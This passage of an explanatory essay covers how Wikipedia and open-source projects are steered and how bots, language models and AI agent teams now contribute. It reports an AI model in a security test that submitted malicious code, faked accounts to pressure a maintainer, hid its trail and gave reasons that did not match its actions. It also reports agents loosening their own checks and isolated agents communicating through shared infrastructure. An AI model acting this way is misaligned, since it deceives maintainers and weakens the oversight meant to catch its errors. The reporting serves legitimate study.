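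On 10 August the Foundation ended this by creating "superprotect", a setting that let only its own staff edit the page. Most disputes on a wiki stay open because anyone with the right permissions can easily undo a change. Under superprotect, the elected administrators could no longer do so.

Nearly 1,000 volunteers signed a letter of protest, a record for Wikimedia, according to The Signpost's *Wikimedia Foundation finances; Superprotect is gone* (2015). German editors also voted 664 to 103 against superprotect, according to a reader's comment on Tony1's *Media Viewer* (2014). Another reader complained there that the campaigners had advertised the vote far more widely than usual.

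The Foundation unlocked the page within weeks but kept superprotect for more than a year. The Signpost (2015) reports that the executive most closely associated with the tool left in April 2015, and that in June all three trustees elected by the community lost their seats to candidates who opposed it. The Foundation removed superprotect that November. Gil (2015), in *WMF product development process/2015-11-05*, wrote that the Foundation had used it only twice, the second time to keep a page stable during a series of software bugs, with the local administrators' permission.

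The editors got superprotect removed without leaving the project, but they did not gain control of the software. Gil wrote that disagreements and delays over new features remained a problem, and promised to ask for feedback earlier. The Foundation still considered itself responsible for making the sites work consistently. Wales had argued in 2014 that hundreds of wikis could not each have a different configuration based on local votes.

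The German editors also did not back everyone who defied the Foundation. They had voted to make Media Viewer opt-in, but DaB. had disabled it completely. According to a German editor's comment on The Signpost's report, the community recalled DaB. as an administrator and did not re-elect him.

The Foundation gave way much faster in June 2025, after it announced a two-week, opt-in trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes an editor who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to Wikipedia's reputation. Others just wrote "yuck". According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the Foundation paused the experiment within days but said it had not abandoned the idea. It also promised not to introduce summaries without involving editors, so even an optional trial now needed their consent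 in practice.

### Rust and the limits of a veto

In Linux, Torvalds can overrule a refusal. Most of the kernel is written in C, a programming language in which a small mistake with memory can crash the computer or let an attacker in. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Torvalds allowed it into the kernel as an experiment in version 6.1, released in 2022. Ojeda (2025) explains in *rust* that the purpose was to find out whether the language was "worth the tradeoffs, technically, procedurally and socially".

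In early 2025, developers wanted to write Rust drivers that used the Linux kernel's DMA layer, which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory directly. Their patch let Rust code call the existing C functions. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA layer, rejected it and said he would do everything he could to stop Rust from spreading. He thought Linux had survived because it had no internal boundaries, and that a second language would create one.

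Torvalds replied on 20 February that the disputed code did not change the DMA layer. It was in a separate directory and only used the layer, like many other parts of the kernel. He said Hellwig was free to ignore Rust, but would then have no say in how Rust programmers used his functions. Soon afterwards, Hellwig stepped down as maintainer of the DMA layer.

Torvalds limited Hellwig's veto to the code Hellwig himself maintained. He did not order anyone to write or maintain Rust code; other volunteers and paid developers did that work. He could hardly have done much more. During the same dispute, Theodore Ts'o, another senior maintainer, wrote that maintainers "actually have very little power" and cannot command people to clean up old code.

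At their annual meeting in December 2025, kernel maintainers declared the Rust experiment over and the language a permanent part of Linux. daily.dev's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment* reports that Rust code in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year, and that millions of Android phones were running some of it. The maintainers of the graphics code planned to require Rust for new drivers within about a year. C still makes up most of the kernel, so the change mainly affects new code.

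### Critics, courts and Congress

Sanger has had less success in changing Wikipedia from outside. His proposals in *Nine Theses* (2025) include returning to his original neutrality policy, allowing competing articles on the same subject, and ending lists of banned sources. He also wants Wikipedia's most powerful users to give their real names, which he says only 14.5% of them do. He would also repeal "Ignore all rules", which he wrote as a joke in 2001 to encourage newcomers and now thinks protects insiders.

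To adopt these ideas, editors would have to use the system that Sanger calls illegitimate. He acknowledges this difficulty in his ninth proposal, where he asks for an elected legislature, since Wikipedia has no clear procedure for making large changes. He also warned that the government might have to act if Wikipedia's leaders remained anonymous. He can no longer argue for his proposals on Wikipedia, because editors banned him in June 2026.

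Politicians in the United States were already applying pressure. In April 2025 Edward Martin, the acting US attorney in Washington, accused Wikipedia of letting foreign actors spread propaganda and questioned the Foundation's status as a tax-exempt charity. In August, Republicans in the House of Representatives began investigating organised manipulation of articles and asked for the account names and internet addresses of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had dealt with. A year later, the investigation still had no publicly recorded outcome.

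One attempt at intimidation seems to have backfired. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify editors it considered antisemitic, partly by tricking them into visiting websites that would record their internet addresses. After the plan leaked in January 2025, editors discussed it for a month and then blocked all links to Heritage's website. The Arbitration Committee did ban eight editors from the subject of Israel and Palestine, but it did so through its own disciplinary process and before Martin's letter.

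Courts have more leverage because they can act against the Foundation, which controls the servers and holds data about editors. In 2024 an Indian news agency, ANI, sued over how Wikipedia described it. A judge ordered the Foundation to reveal who had made the edits and warned that the court could have Wikipedia blocked in India. That October, the Foundation followed the court's orders to take down an article about the lawsuit. India's Supreme Court overturned the removal order in May 2025, but the defamation case continued.

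Wikipedia refuses to carry advertising, so businesses cannot pressure it with an advertising boycott either. Steinsson compares it with Facebook, which quickly expanded its rules against hate speech when businesses organised such a boycott in 2020. But the Foundation depends on donations, and Martin's threat to its charitable status threatened that income.

### Copying the text without the editors

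Anyone who can't change Wikipedia can still copy it. In 2023, separate encyclopedias appeared that started from the Russian and Chinese editions and followed those countries' government policies. Elon Musk started the AI-generated Grokipedia to correct what he saw as Wikipedia's bias, and it also reuses many Wikipedia articles. Ethan Zuckerman criticised Grokipedia in Prospect in December 2025 for blending established knowledge into a single opaque voice.

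The Spanish editors put pressure on Wikipedia because it lost contributors when they left. Grokipedia copied Wikipedia's text without taking its editors. It has given people who dislike Wikipedia's rules another encyclopedia to read, but nobody has shown that it has drawn away many editors or changed those rules. It may attract readers, and since Wikipedia recruits its editors from among its readers, that could weaken Wikipedia slowly.

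### Levers that have worked

The attempts that succeeded mostly changed what contributors could conveniently do or what the project would accept. Software defaults are one example. Anyone with an account could switch off Media Viewer with a few clicks, so both sides presumably fought over the default because they expected most people to leave it alone. In September 2013, an English Wikipedia administrator had changed VisualEditor, a new editing tool, from a default into an option that users had to switch on. The Foundation had wanted it on by default, but one edit to the site's code changed what every editor saw first.

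There is better data on Huggle, a tool for rejecting suspicious edits. When newcomers who had been reverted wrote on a talk page, Huggle users answered 7% of them, while editors who reverted by hand answered 56%. Part of this gap must come from the kinds of edits that Huggle users deal with. In 2010, tools made 40% of the reverts of good-faith newcomers. If all of these tools had Huggle's reply rate, about 36% of the reverted newcomers who wrote would have got an answer (0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 56), down from 56% with no tools. But no one had proposed a rule that editors should stop talking to newcomers, and such a rule would surely have failed.

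Acceptance rules can also have a large effect. Citations to a source disappear much sooner once Wikipedia's editors have judged it unreliable, though editors were probably already removing some of them while they debated the source's reliability. The graphics maintainers' planned rule on Rust would be stronger, since a programmer with a new driver in C would have nowhere to submit it.

There is weaker evidence that templates, such as rule banners and "citation needed" tags, change people's behaviour. Research on rule banners covers who added them and when, but not how much effect they had. Researchers could test "citation needed" tags by randomly adding them to half of a set of unsourced sentences and counting how many in each half had a source a year later.

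Volunteers choose their own tasks, but people can be paid to do specific work. Google, whose Android phones run Linux, employs some of the developers who write Rust for the kernel. On Wikipedia, the researchers who added text to articles about Spanish cities made a lasting improvement without persuading any volunteers to write about Spain. They still needed editors to leave their work in place, and the Dutch editor deleted it.

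These levers work better in combination. In Linux, programmers were willing to write Rust and some were paid to, Torvalds stopped one maintainer from blocking it, and the graphics maintainers then planned to require it in their area. BibDesk's rewrite had a widely shared goal and an agreed freeze, but nobody would work on it full-time or refuse new features for the old version.

### Protecting a purpose or a mistake

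Resistance to advertising in 2002 protected Wikipedia's aim of neutrality. Advertising would have given businesses influence over the encyclopedia, and the Foundation would have found it hard to give up the income later. Refusing it has been expensive. Steinsson cites a 2013 estimate that valued Wikipedia's advertising space at up to $5 billion a year.

Media Viewer is a less clear case, because editors voted on a feature that was mainly for readers. Thoma mentions a survey in which about 60% of users liked it, but critics thought the survey was biased. The editors had a point about the quality of the software. Wales himself wrote during the dispute that he had been frustrated by the release of inadequate software without enough consultation.

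BibDesk's developers kept the program useful throughout, which a failed rewrite might not have done, but they may also have unintentionally protected a mistake. In 2010 the program still relied on BibTeX, despite repeated requests from users who wanted it to work with other writing software. A project whose programmers work on whatever they find worthwhile can easily neglect users who can't write the code themselves. The power to refuse outside interference also protected the administrators who captured Croatian Wikipedia.

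A project is easier to steer if it can test a change before it has to accept or reject it. The kernel developers did this with Rust by allowing it in limited areas and letting reluctant maintainers ignore it. After several years, they had working drivers to judge. Hellwig may still be right to worry about the burden of two languages, but the maintainers now have some experience of it.

Wikipedia's editors stopped the AI summaries before the trial could produce similar evidence. They reasonably worried that readers might blame Wikipedia for a machine's mistakes even if the summaries carried a warning. Heise online reports that people trusted the summaries in an earlier, smaller experiment. That trust is a concern if the summaries are wrong. Editors could instead have agreed to have volunteers compare a few hundred summaries with the articles and count the errors, without showing the summaries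 to readers.

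## What happens when bots and language models edit alongside people?

Programs were editing Wikipedia long before its editors rejected the AI summaries. Wikipedia bots revert vandalism, repair links and update templates from their own accounts, without a person approving each change. They respond to traces more like termites than like people, because a given pattern on a page always triggers the same change. Two bots with incompatible rules could therefore undo each other's work for years if neither owner noticed.

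### Did Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) looked for fights between bots by counting reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average person reverted other people 3 times.

Bots also make far more edits than people. About 0.2% of edits by bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots, whereas 7.9% of people's edits reverted other people. More surprisingly, the bots' reverts often went both ways. In 46% of pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, each had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of such pairs of people. The bots typically took about a month to respond, and some exchanges continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots behaved "as unpredictably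 and as inefficiently as the humans", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of these reverts were fights. Both were experienced Wikipedians, and one worked for the Wikimedia Foundation. They collected reverts between bots in seven editions up to the end of 2016 and read page histories, approval requests and discussions to find out what the bots had been doing.

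One supposed bot fight involved a redirect, a page that sends readers from one title to another. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and a bot called Xqbot updated an old redirect to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots were running the same code to keep the redirect in line with editors' changes, but by the usual definition DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot.

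Redirects accounted for 45% of the reverts between bots in English articles, and links between language editions accounted for another 49%. Geiger and Halfaker identified only 1.4% of these reverts as fights. Even if every unclear case were also a fight, the total would be about 3%.

They also found that 93.2% of the English reverts got no revert in return on the same article. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 46% because that figure covers everything a pair of bots did across the encyclopedia. Two bots that maintain redirects on thousands of pages will eventually each undo one of the other's edits somewhere.

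The reanalysis may understate conflict in the earlier period because it includes a clean-up in 2013. Wikidata, a shared database, had made the old links between language editions unnecessary, so an approved bot called Addbot removed them, reverting 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Tsvetkova and colleagues also thought Wikidata had ended most of the conflict they had measured.

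A few of the conflicts between bots were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, FrescoBot kept shortening links on a list of mathematical topics and Mathbot kept restoring the longer form, with 41 reverts in total. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT put them back, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II still labeled its edits as "rescuing" sources, which would have misled anyone who relied on its edit comments. The owner fixed the bug after several people complained. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later case study by Newcomb and Mangane of four bots including AnomieBOT, found some malfunctions but no conflict.

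### How a bot gets permission

In their explanation, Tsvetkova and colleagues also overlooked English Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, a committee of programmers and other editors that has existed since 2004. A bot's owner applies for permission for the bot to do one specific task, anyone can raise concerns, and the group may ask for a trial run first. Addbot's owner had made 31 applications for that account before applying to have it remove the links.

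Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless and useful and to have separate accounts and responsible operators. Bots must describe what they are doing in their edit comments and usually have to wait ten seconds between edits. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and the Bot Approvals Group can withdraw its approval if the owner ignores complaints.

Approval did not prevent the long dispute over link formats, but it made the bots easier to correct. A bot repeats the same task under its own name, so people can find all its mistakes together and the owner can fix the cause once.

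Even approved bots can create more articles than people can look after. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions of Wikipedia. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, one user automatically created more than a million articles of disputed quality.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit badly into this system. A person can ask a chatbot for an article and post the result from an ordinary account without applying for approval. Each article may also contain different mistakes.

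### Fluent text and real citations

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* gave an early estimate of how common AI-written articles were among new ones in 2024. Two AI detectors, set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, flagged over 5% of new English articles and a smaller share in German, French and Italian. Allowing for false alarms, at least 4% of the new English articles were probably AI-written. If the detectors missed half of the AI text, the true share would be about 8%.

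Later evidence covers narrower groups of editors. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that a detector flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles written through its editing programmes since 2022, or 5.8%. Invented sources were fairly rare among them. According to hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), a summary of the same post, the more serious problem was plausible sentences that cited real sources which did not support them. Staff spent a lot of time moving articles back to drafts, cutting claims they could not verify and recommending deletions.

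Detectors can't do this checking, because they estimate who wrote a sentence, not whether it is true. Wiki Education says in its July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that it uses a detector's flag only to choose text for closer checking. It also emails the participant automatically.

Wikipedia's editors have meanwhile tightened the rules on AI-generated text. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that in February 2026 almost two thirds of voters on German Wikipedia supported a ban on AI-generated articles. English Wikipedia's guideline of November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, was only that editors should not use language models to write new articles "from scratch". On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite any article content.

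Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions to Wikipedia's ban. Editors may use a language model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, which they must check before accepting, and to translate articles. Just over 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). One reason was their workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about AI problems had left editors "overwhelmed".

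The ban lets editors reject AI text without arguing over each article, but they still have to recognise it. According to the guideline, some people naturally write like a language model.

### Fifty-five editors and a quarter of the new text

Korean Wikipedia tried controlled use of AI instead of a ban. A local editor, with support from Wikimedia Korea, built an AI tool called WikiVault, which people use almost entirely to translate English Wikipedia articles. Editors must switch it on in their settings, and the site tags every edit they make with it. Song, Yoo and colleagues could therefore count its use from these tags, without an AI-text detector, in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026).

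Only 55 people used WikiVault in roughly the first ten months, and most were experienced editors. They created 11.1% of the new articles and added 27% of the new text, measured in bytes, with 0.63% of the edits. The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, compared with about 400 for all other edits. This difference shows how much text a reviewer may have to check after one click, but it isn't a fair comparison of writing speed because many ordinary edits are small corrections.

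The tool made some daunting work possible, and one editor finally translated an article he had put off for two decades. Another editor usually published translations immediately and planned to review them later. A third said that 3,366 unreviewed translations remained in the backlog.

Korean editors created a separate list for unreviewed WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it. The backlog persisted, and on 23 February 2026 they limited each person's daily use of the tool. The editor who proposed limits feared that people would otherwise demand a complete ban on AI.

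Song and colleagues also found that translations brought over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it. All ten of their interviewees had used WikiVault, so the interviews may underrepresent editors who only dealt with the results.

### Patches from AI agents

In open-source software, AI coding agents can write a patch, test it and submit it to a project. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 33,000 patches from five agents on GitHub, all in projects that more than 100 users had starred, or bookmarked.

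Maintainers accept many of these patches, but the measured rates vary. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 68.0% for GitHub's Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives 83% and 45% for the same two agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports 85.8% for a sample of 20,993 Codex patches. The studies presumably differ in how patches were selected and counted, so small differences between agents mean little. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude had the highest acceptance rate, even though people used it in larger and more complex projects.

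Acceptance rates also vary with the kind of work. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine chores and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that maintainers of popular projects accepted agents' patches less often than people's. Another comparison found that patches programmers made with Claude Code were accepted less often than patches the same programmers wrote themselves in the same projects. Agents have improved quickly, so these gaps may already be smaller.

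Projects sometimes reject an AI agent's code for reasons other than its quality. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 717 representative patches. Of the rejected ones, 35.7% had clearly failed because of the agent, and 31.2% had run into constraints in the project's workflow. The researchers could not find a reason for the other 33.1%.

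A project's past treatment of agent patches also helps predict whether it will accept the next one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches meant to make software faster. If one project had previously accepted ten percentage points more of its agent patches than another, its odds of accepting a new one were 1.3 times as high. A patch with a 50% chance in the second project would have about a 57% chance in the first. Maintainers closed 111 Copilot patches without comment, accepting 41 and rejecting 70. The two groups had similar descriptions and similar amounts of changed code, but the accepted patches came from projects that had previously accepted a larger share of agent patches.

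Some projects in that study accepted no agent patches. Other projects have written policies against AI-assisted contributions, including Gentoo, a Linux distribution that forbade them in April 2024, and QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, which adopted its policy of declining them in June 2025. Both cited uncertainty about copyright, so the burden on reviewers is not the only reason for such bans.

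The burden on reviewers is hard to measure. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports an average of 4.94 reviews per Copilot patch and 1.39 per Codex patch. Dividing by the acceptance rates gives about 7.3 reviews per accepted Copilot patch and 1.8 per accepted Codex patch. The Copilot patches may have been harder, or their projects stricter, and a review can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. But in a set of rejected patches that researchers labelled by hand, the most common causes of rejection included reviewers abandoning the patch, which suggests that their attention was scarce.

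### Cheap to write, slow to check

AI has made traces much easier to produce on both Wikipedia and open-source projects, but people still need time to judge them, so review becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose that five volunteers each spend five hours a week on a project, a patch takes five hours to write, and a maintainer needs an hour to check it. The volunteers submit five patches a week, and the maintainer spends five hours checking them. If an agent cuts the writing time to 15 minutes, the same volunteers can submit 100 patches a week, which would take 100 hours to check. Unless the maintainer finds more time, the project can still accept at most five a week, even if all 100 are good. Writing patches faster would only lengthen the queue, but halving the time it takes to check one would raise the limit to ten a week.

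Wikipedia used to have an advantage over vandals because an editor could recognise a blanked page and restore it in seconds. Language models can now produce a fluent paragraph with a real but irrelevant source, which takes one click to publish and perhaps half an hour to check. Neat formatting and references were once a sign that somebody had taken trouble over an article, but they are now very weak evidence of that. Sources are also becoming harder to judge. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

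Programmers can run a patch, and automatic tests reject some bad ones before a person looks. Bots also review patches written by agents more often than patches written by people. But tests can't show whether a project's maintainers want a feature or will be able to maintain it. The Korean limit deals with the bottleneck more directly by slowing production until reviewers can catch up. It works only because the edits go through one tool. An editor who pastes text from an ordinary chatbot leaves no tag and has no daily limit.

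### Fake support for a malicious patch

Overloaded maintainers are also easier to deceive. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models on a cybersecurity challenge when one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, targeted a real open-source project. AISI (2026) reported in October that the model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

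The person behind the xz backdoor had spent years earning trust, whereas the model tried to fake support within days. AISI's *Incident Report* says that when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

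The model may not always have believed it was dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. However, it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to its actions, and a maintainer would have been safer judging the code than the explanations that came with it.

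## Do teams of AI agents behave like these human projects?

An AI agent here is a language model that works on a task in steps and can use tools, such as a text editor or a place to store notes. Agents can coordinate through traces much as Fire's programmers did, even when nobody has told them that other agents exist. But agents in a team are often copies of one model, and they can't quit, so a team may change direction for different reasons than Wikipedia did.

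### Four agents and a store of notes

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store where it could save intermediate results. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents, but all four agents shared it. Two of the agents had halves of one problem, and neither could solve it without a number that only the other could work out.

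In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to multiply C_B, the digit sum of 861298, by C_A, the digit sum of 659838. It couldn't calculate C_A because only agent 2 had 659838. Agent 2 also needed C_B, which only agent 0 could calculate.

Both agents checked the store and found it empty. Agent 0 then saved its value, 34, and agent 2 saved its value, 39, under the names from the task. When they checked again, each found the name of the value it was missing and read that value. They checked the store once more and submitted the right answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326. The run took about three minutes.

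The other two agents had separate problems about number sequences, and each saved its answer as "eighth_term". Agent 3's answer, 77, overwrote agent 1's 52. Agent 1 read the 77, noted that it was wrong, and still submitted 52.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, so most of the results come from two versions. Astra's two paired agents both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in the first version and 47 of 50 in the second. When the researchers gave each agent a private store, without changing the instructions or commands, both agents were right in 0 of 50 runs in each version. The main experiment covered nine models, and no pair succeeded in any of the 1,214 valid runs in which no agent read another's entry.

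The instructions also told the agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed this instruction, the number of runs in which an Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, again in both versions. Every paired agent looked in the store at the start, when it was empty. Nearly all of those given the instruction looked again after their partner had saved something, but none of the others did. In about half of the runs without the instruction, neither partner saved anything. Wikipedia's editors have watchlists because a trace doesn't help someone who looked before it appeared.

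Models differed mainly in whether they left traces. In 100 runs of the first version, no paired agent running Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saved its half, so its partner had nothing to find. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, every Gemini pair succeeded. Across all the models, there were 501 runs in which an agent saw a listing with an entry it had not written, and in 493 of them an agent read such an entry.

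### Did the agents mean to communicate?

Agents in the experiment used each other's notes, but the experiment doesn't show that they wrote them for each other. Astra's paired agents saved a result in 50 of 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. They couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so these runs don't show what they would have done if they had known about a partner.

The agents' written reasoning also suggests that the notes were private. In the first version of the main experiment, only 21 of the 381 paired agents that read another agent's entry mentioned another worker or process, and none of Astra's 100 did. They seem to have looked up a variable that the task had named, as a programmer might use an existing function without wondering who wrote it.

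Some of the reads were accidents. When the second researcher used different wording, agents running GPT-5 nano read another agent's entry in 17 of 50 runs. Usually the reader had saved its own note under a name such as "calc" and was trying to get it back, but another agent had replaced it. None of these pairs got the right answer. Astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs with the new wording, but Astra was also set to do less reasoning in these runs, so the wording may not be the only cause.

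Accidental channels also exist outside experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any store that agents share as a communication channel. Operators should give each agent separate storage unless they want agents to share it, and record who wrote what.

Agents can also address each other openly. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model predicted the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, with a limited number of tests for each. An agent's score depended only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned that a shared message board was available, but did not mention other agents or ask the agents to post.

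When all five copies had the same functions and eight tests for each, Astra's agents posted about 35 messages per run and Gemini 4 Argon's about 29. Three of the four Anthropic models posted nothing. Argon benefited most from the board, which raised its average score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect. In a run that the researchers examined closely, Argon's agents asked each other to hold their tests until the first results were in, then ran complementary tests. Agents running Claude Fable 5.1 mostly solved the problems alone and posted a summary at the end, which hardly any other agent read.

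Agents' messages led to more messages when they were useful. With 16 tests per function, agents running OpenAI's Sol posted about 3.5 messages per run before they first read another agent's message, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted another 31.8 if they shared all their functions, but only 7.7 if they shared none. The researchers controlled how much the tasks overlapped, so this is better evidence that one contribution stimulates the next than the clusters of edits on Wikipedia are.

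Eichhorn and colleagues also removed the message board and left a note from an invented agent in a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. Agents running Astra and Sol wrote messages there in every run with four or eight tests per function. Almost every agent running Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, found the note, but none replied. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to communicate. The experiment shows that many agents respond to a note they find, but not how they would make first contact without one.

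### What planning adds to a shared artifact

Engineers who want a team of agents to build software usually add some planning and checking to the shared artifact. The table compares four such teams, one from Pugachev's *CodeCRDT* (2025), one from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, and two from Jiang and Lysenko's *Instant Software Factories* (2026).

| Team | Agents | Where they coordinate | How they divide the work | What checks it |
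|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web apps (Pugachev) | Up to 5 | A live document | One agent outlines the parts and others claim them | An evaluator agent |
| C compiler (Carlini) | 16 | A Git repository | Agents claim tasks in writing | Tests that Carlini prepared |
| Security tool (Jiang and Lysenko) | About 30 | GitHub | Each agent has a standing objective and a schedule | Automatic tests and a person |
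| Test system (Jiang and Lysenko) | Five roles | A database of tasks | One role sorts the failures and another fixes them | A judge agent and a person |

Pugachev's agents all type into the same document at once. One agent first writes a skeleton of the program with gaps marked "TODO". To claim a gap, another agent writes its name on it, waits 50 milliseconds, and checks that the name is still there. If two agents claim the same gap at once, the software keeps one name and the other agent tries again. The names let agents see work in progress, which BibDesk's volunteers could not see in its codebase.

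Pugachev compared agents working in parallel with agents working one after another, in 600 runs on six small programs. Parallel work was 21.1% faster for a game of tic-tac-toe, whose parts are fairly independent, and 39.4% slower for a program that animates algorithms, whose parts have to stay coordinated. On average, it was 13.1% slower. The slowdown is partly misleading because parallel agents also wrote 82–189% more code on the complex tasks.

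The software combined the agents' edits without a single failure, but the resulting program might still not work. Two agents could declare the same thing or expect different types of data. Pugachev looked for such conflicts in 60 of the runs and estimates a rate of 5–10%, but also reports 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures contradict each other. Wikipedia has the same kind of problem when every paragraph of an article is fine but the sections don't fit together.

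In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the much larger job of writing a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux 6.9 for three families of processors.

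Nobody intervened while the agents worked, but Carlini had chosen the goal and built the tests and feedback that kept them on it. A compiler suits this approach because there is plenty of existing C code to try it on, and a compiled program that fails to run reveals a mistake. Carlini couldn't fix some limitations, including the lack of a compiler for 16-bit x86 code (sahilds1, 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He argues that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the implementation, according to Willison's summary of the review, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

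The agents working on Jiang and Lysenko's security tool most closely resemble the volunteers in open-source projects. The tool applies security patches to the outside code that programs depend on. Each agent starts on a schedule, reads what is on GitHub, does one limited task, and stops. No central program assigns the work. Some agents look for bugs and report them as "issues" (entries on GitHub's task list), and others pick up the issues and submit fixes.

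As the agents joined over 11 days, patches merged into the tool rose from 2.2 a day to about 35. The patches fixed 450 of the 704 issues opened during the 15-day study, typically within two days. On one sampled day, the agents cost $17 per merged patch, excluding the cost of running tests. The operators were changing the agents' instructions at the same time, so it is unclear from the study how much of the increase came from this way of organising the work.

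At least 25 of the 450 fixes (5.6%) were wrong or incomplete. Other agents found most of them, and 22 were found within a day of the merge. Releases to users were less frequent than merges, which left time to correct 14 before they shipped, but seven reached users uncorrected.

People still had to approve nearly every patch, though it is unclear how much this helped. One reviewer approved 502 patches in 15 days without asking for any changes. That is about 33 a day, or five and a half hours of reading a day at ten minutes per patch. An automatic merge queue, which retests patches just before merging them, rejected 29 that failed.

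Agents also maintained the test system for a separate product, using a central list of tasks and a judge that rejected narrow fixes. They merged 21 fixes at a cost of $41 each, and people amended seven of them. The fixes dealt with 16% of the known types of defect. When the researchers replayed 14 fixes, the fault came back in three. The operators stopped this team on day 16. The two teams had such different jobs that the results don't show which design is better. None of the three sources compares the same team with and without a manager.

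Some teams of AI agents are much larger. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that about 10,000 agents collaborated on the recent breakthrough in the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

### Agents that write their own task list

The agents on the security tool filed 95% of the new issues, so they largely decided what the team would work on. They also wrote 40 of the 58 patches that changed its automatic checks. Two language models classified seven of these patches as loosening the checks. In one case, agents moved slow tests of the whole program to a nightly run. This sped up the checks during the day, but a patch that broke something could now be merged before the test that would have caught it had run.

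Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that the agents were deliberately making their work look better, but they did not test whether the changes to the checks let more mistakes through. People reviewed these changes, and the maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions. But a series of reasonable edits can leave a project with weaker rules than anyone would have chosen, as with the loosely watched banners on Wikipedia's rules.

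A count of closed issues is a poor measure of progress for such a team. If one agent reported ten trivial faults and another fixed them, the count would rise by ten even though no user had noticed the faults. Jiang and Lysenko start with the 450 fixes, keep the 425 that reached users, and subtract the seven known to be wrong, which leaves at most 418 correct ones. They also want to value each issue by a standard the agents cannot edit, and to judge fixes with tests the agents cannot see.

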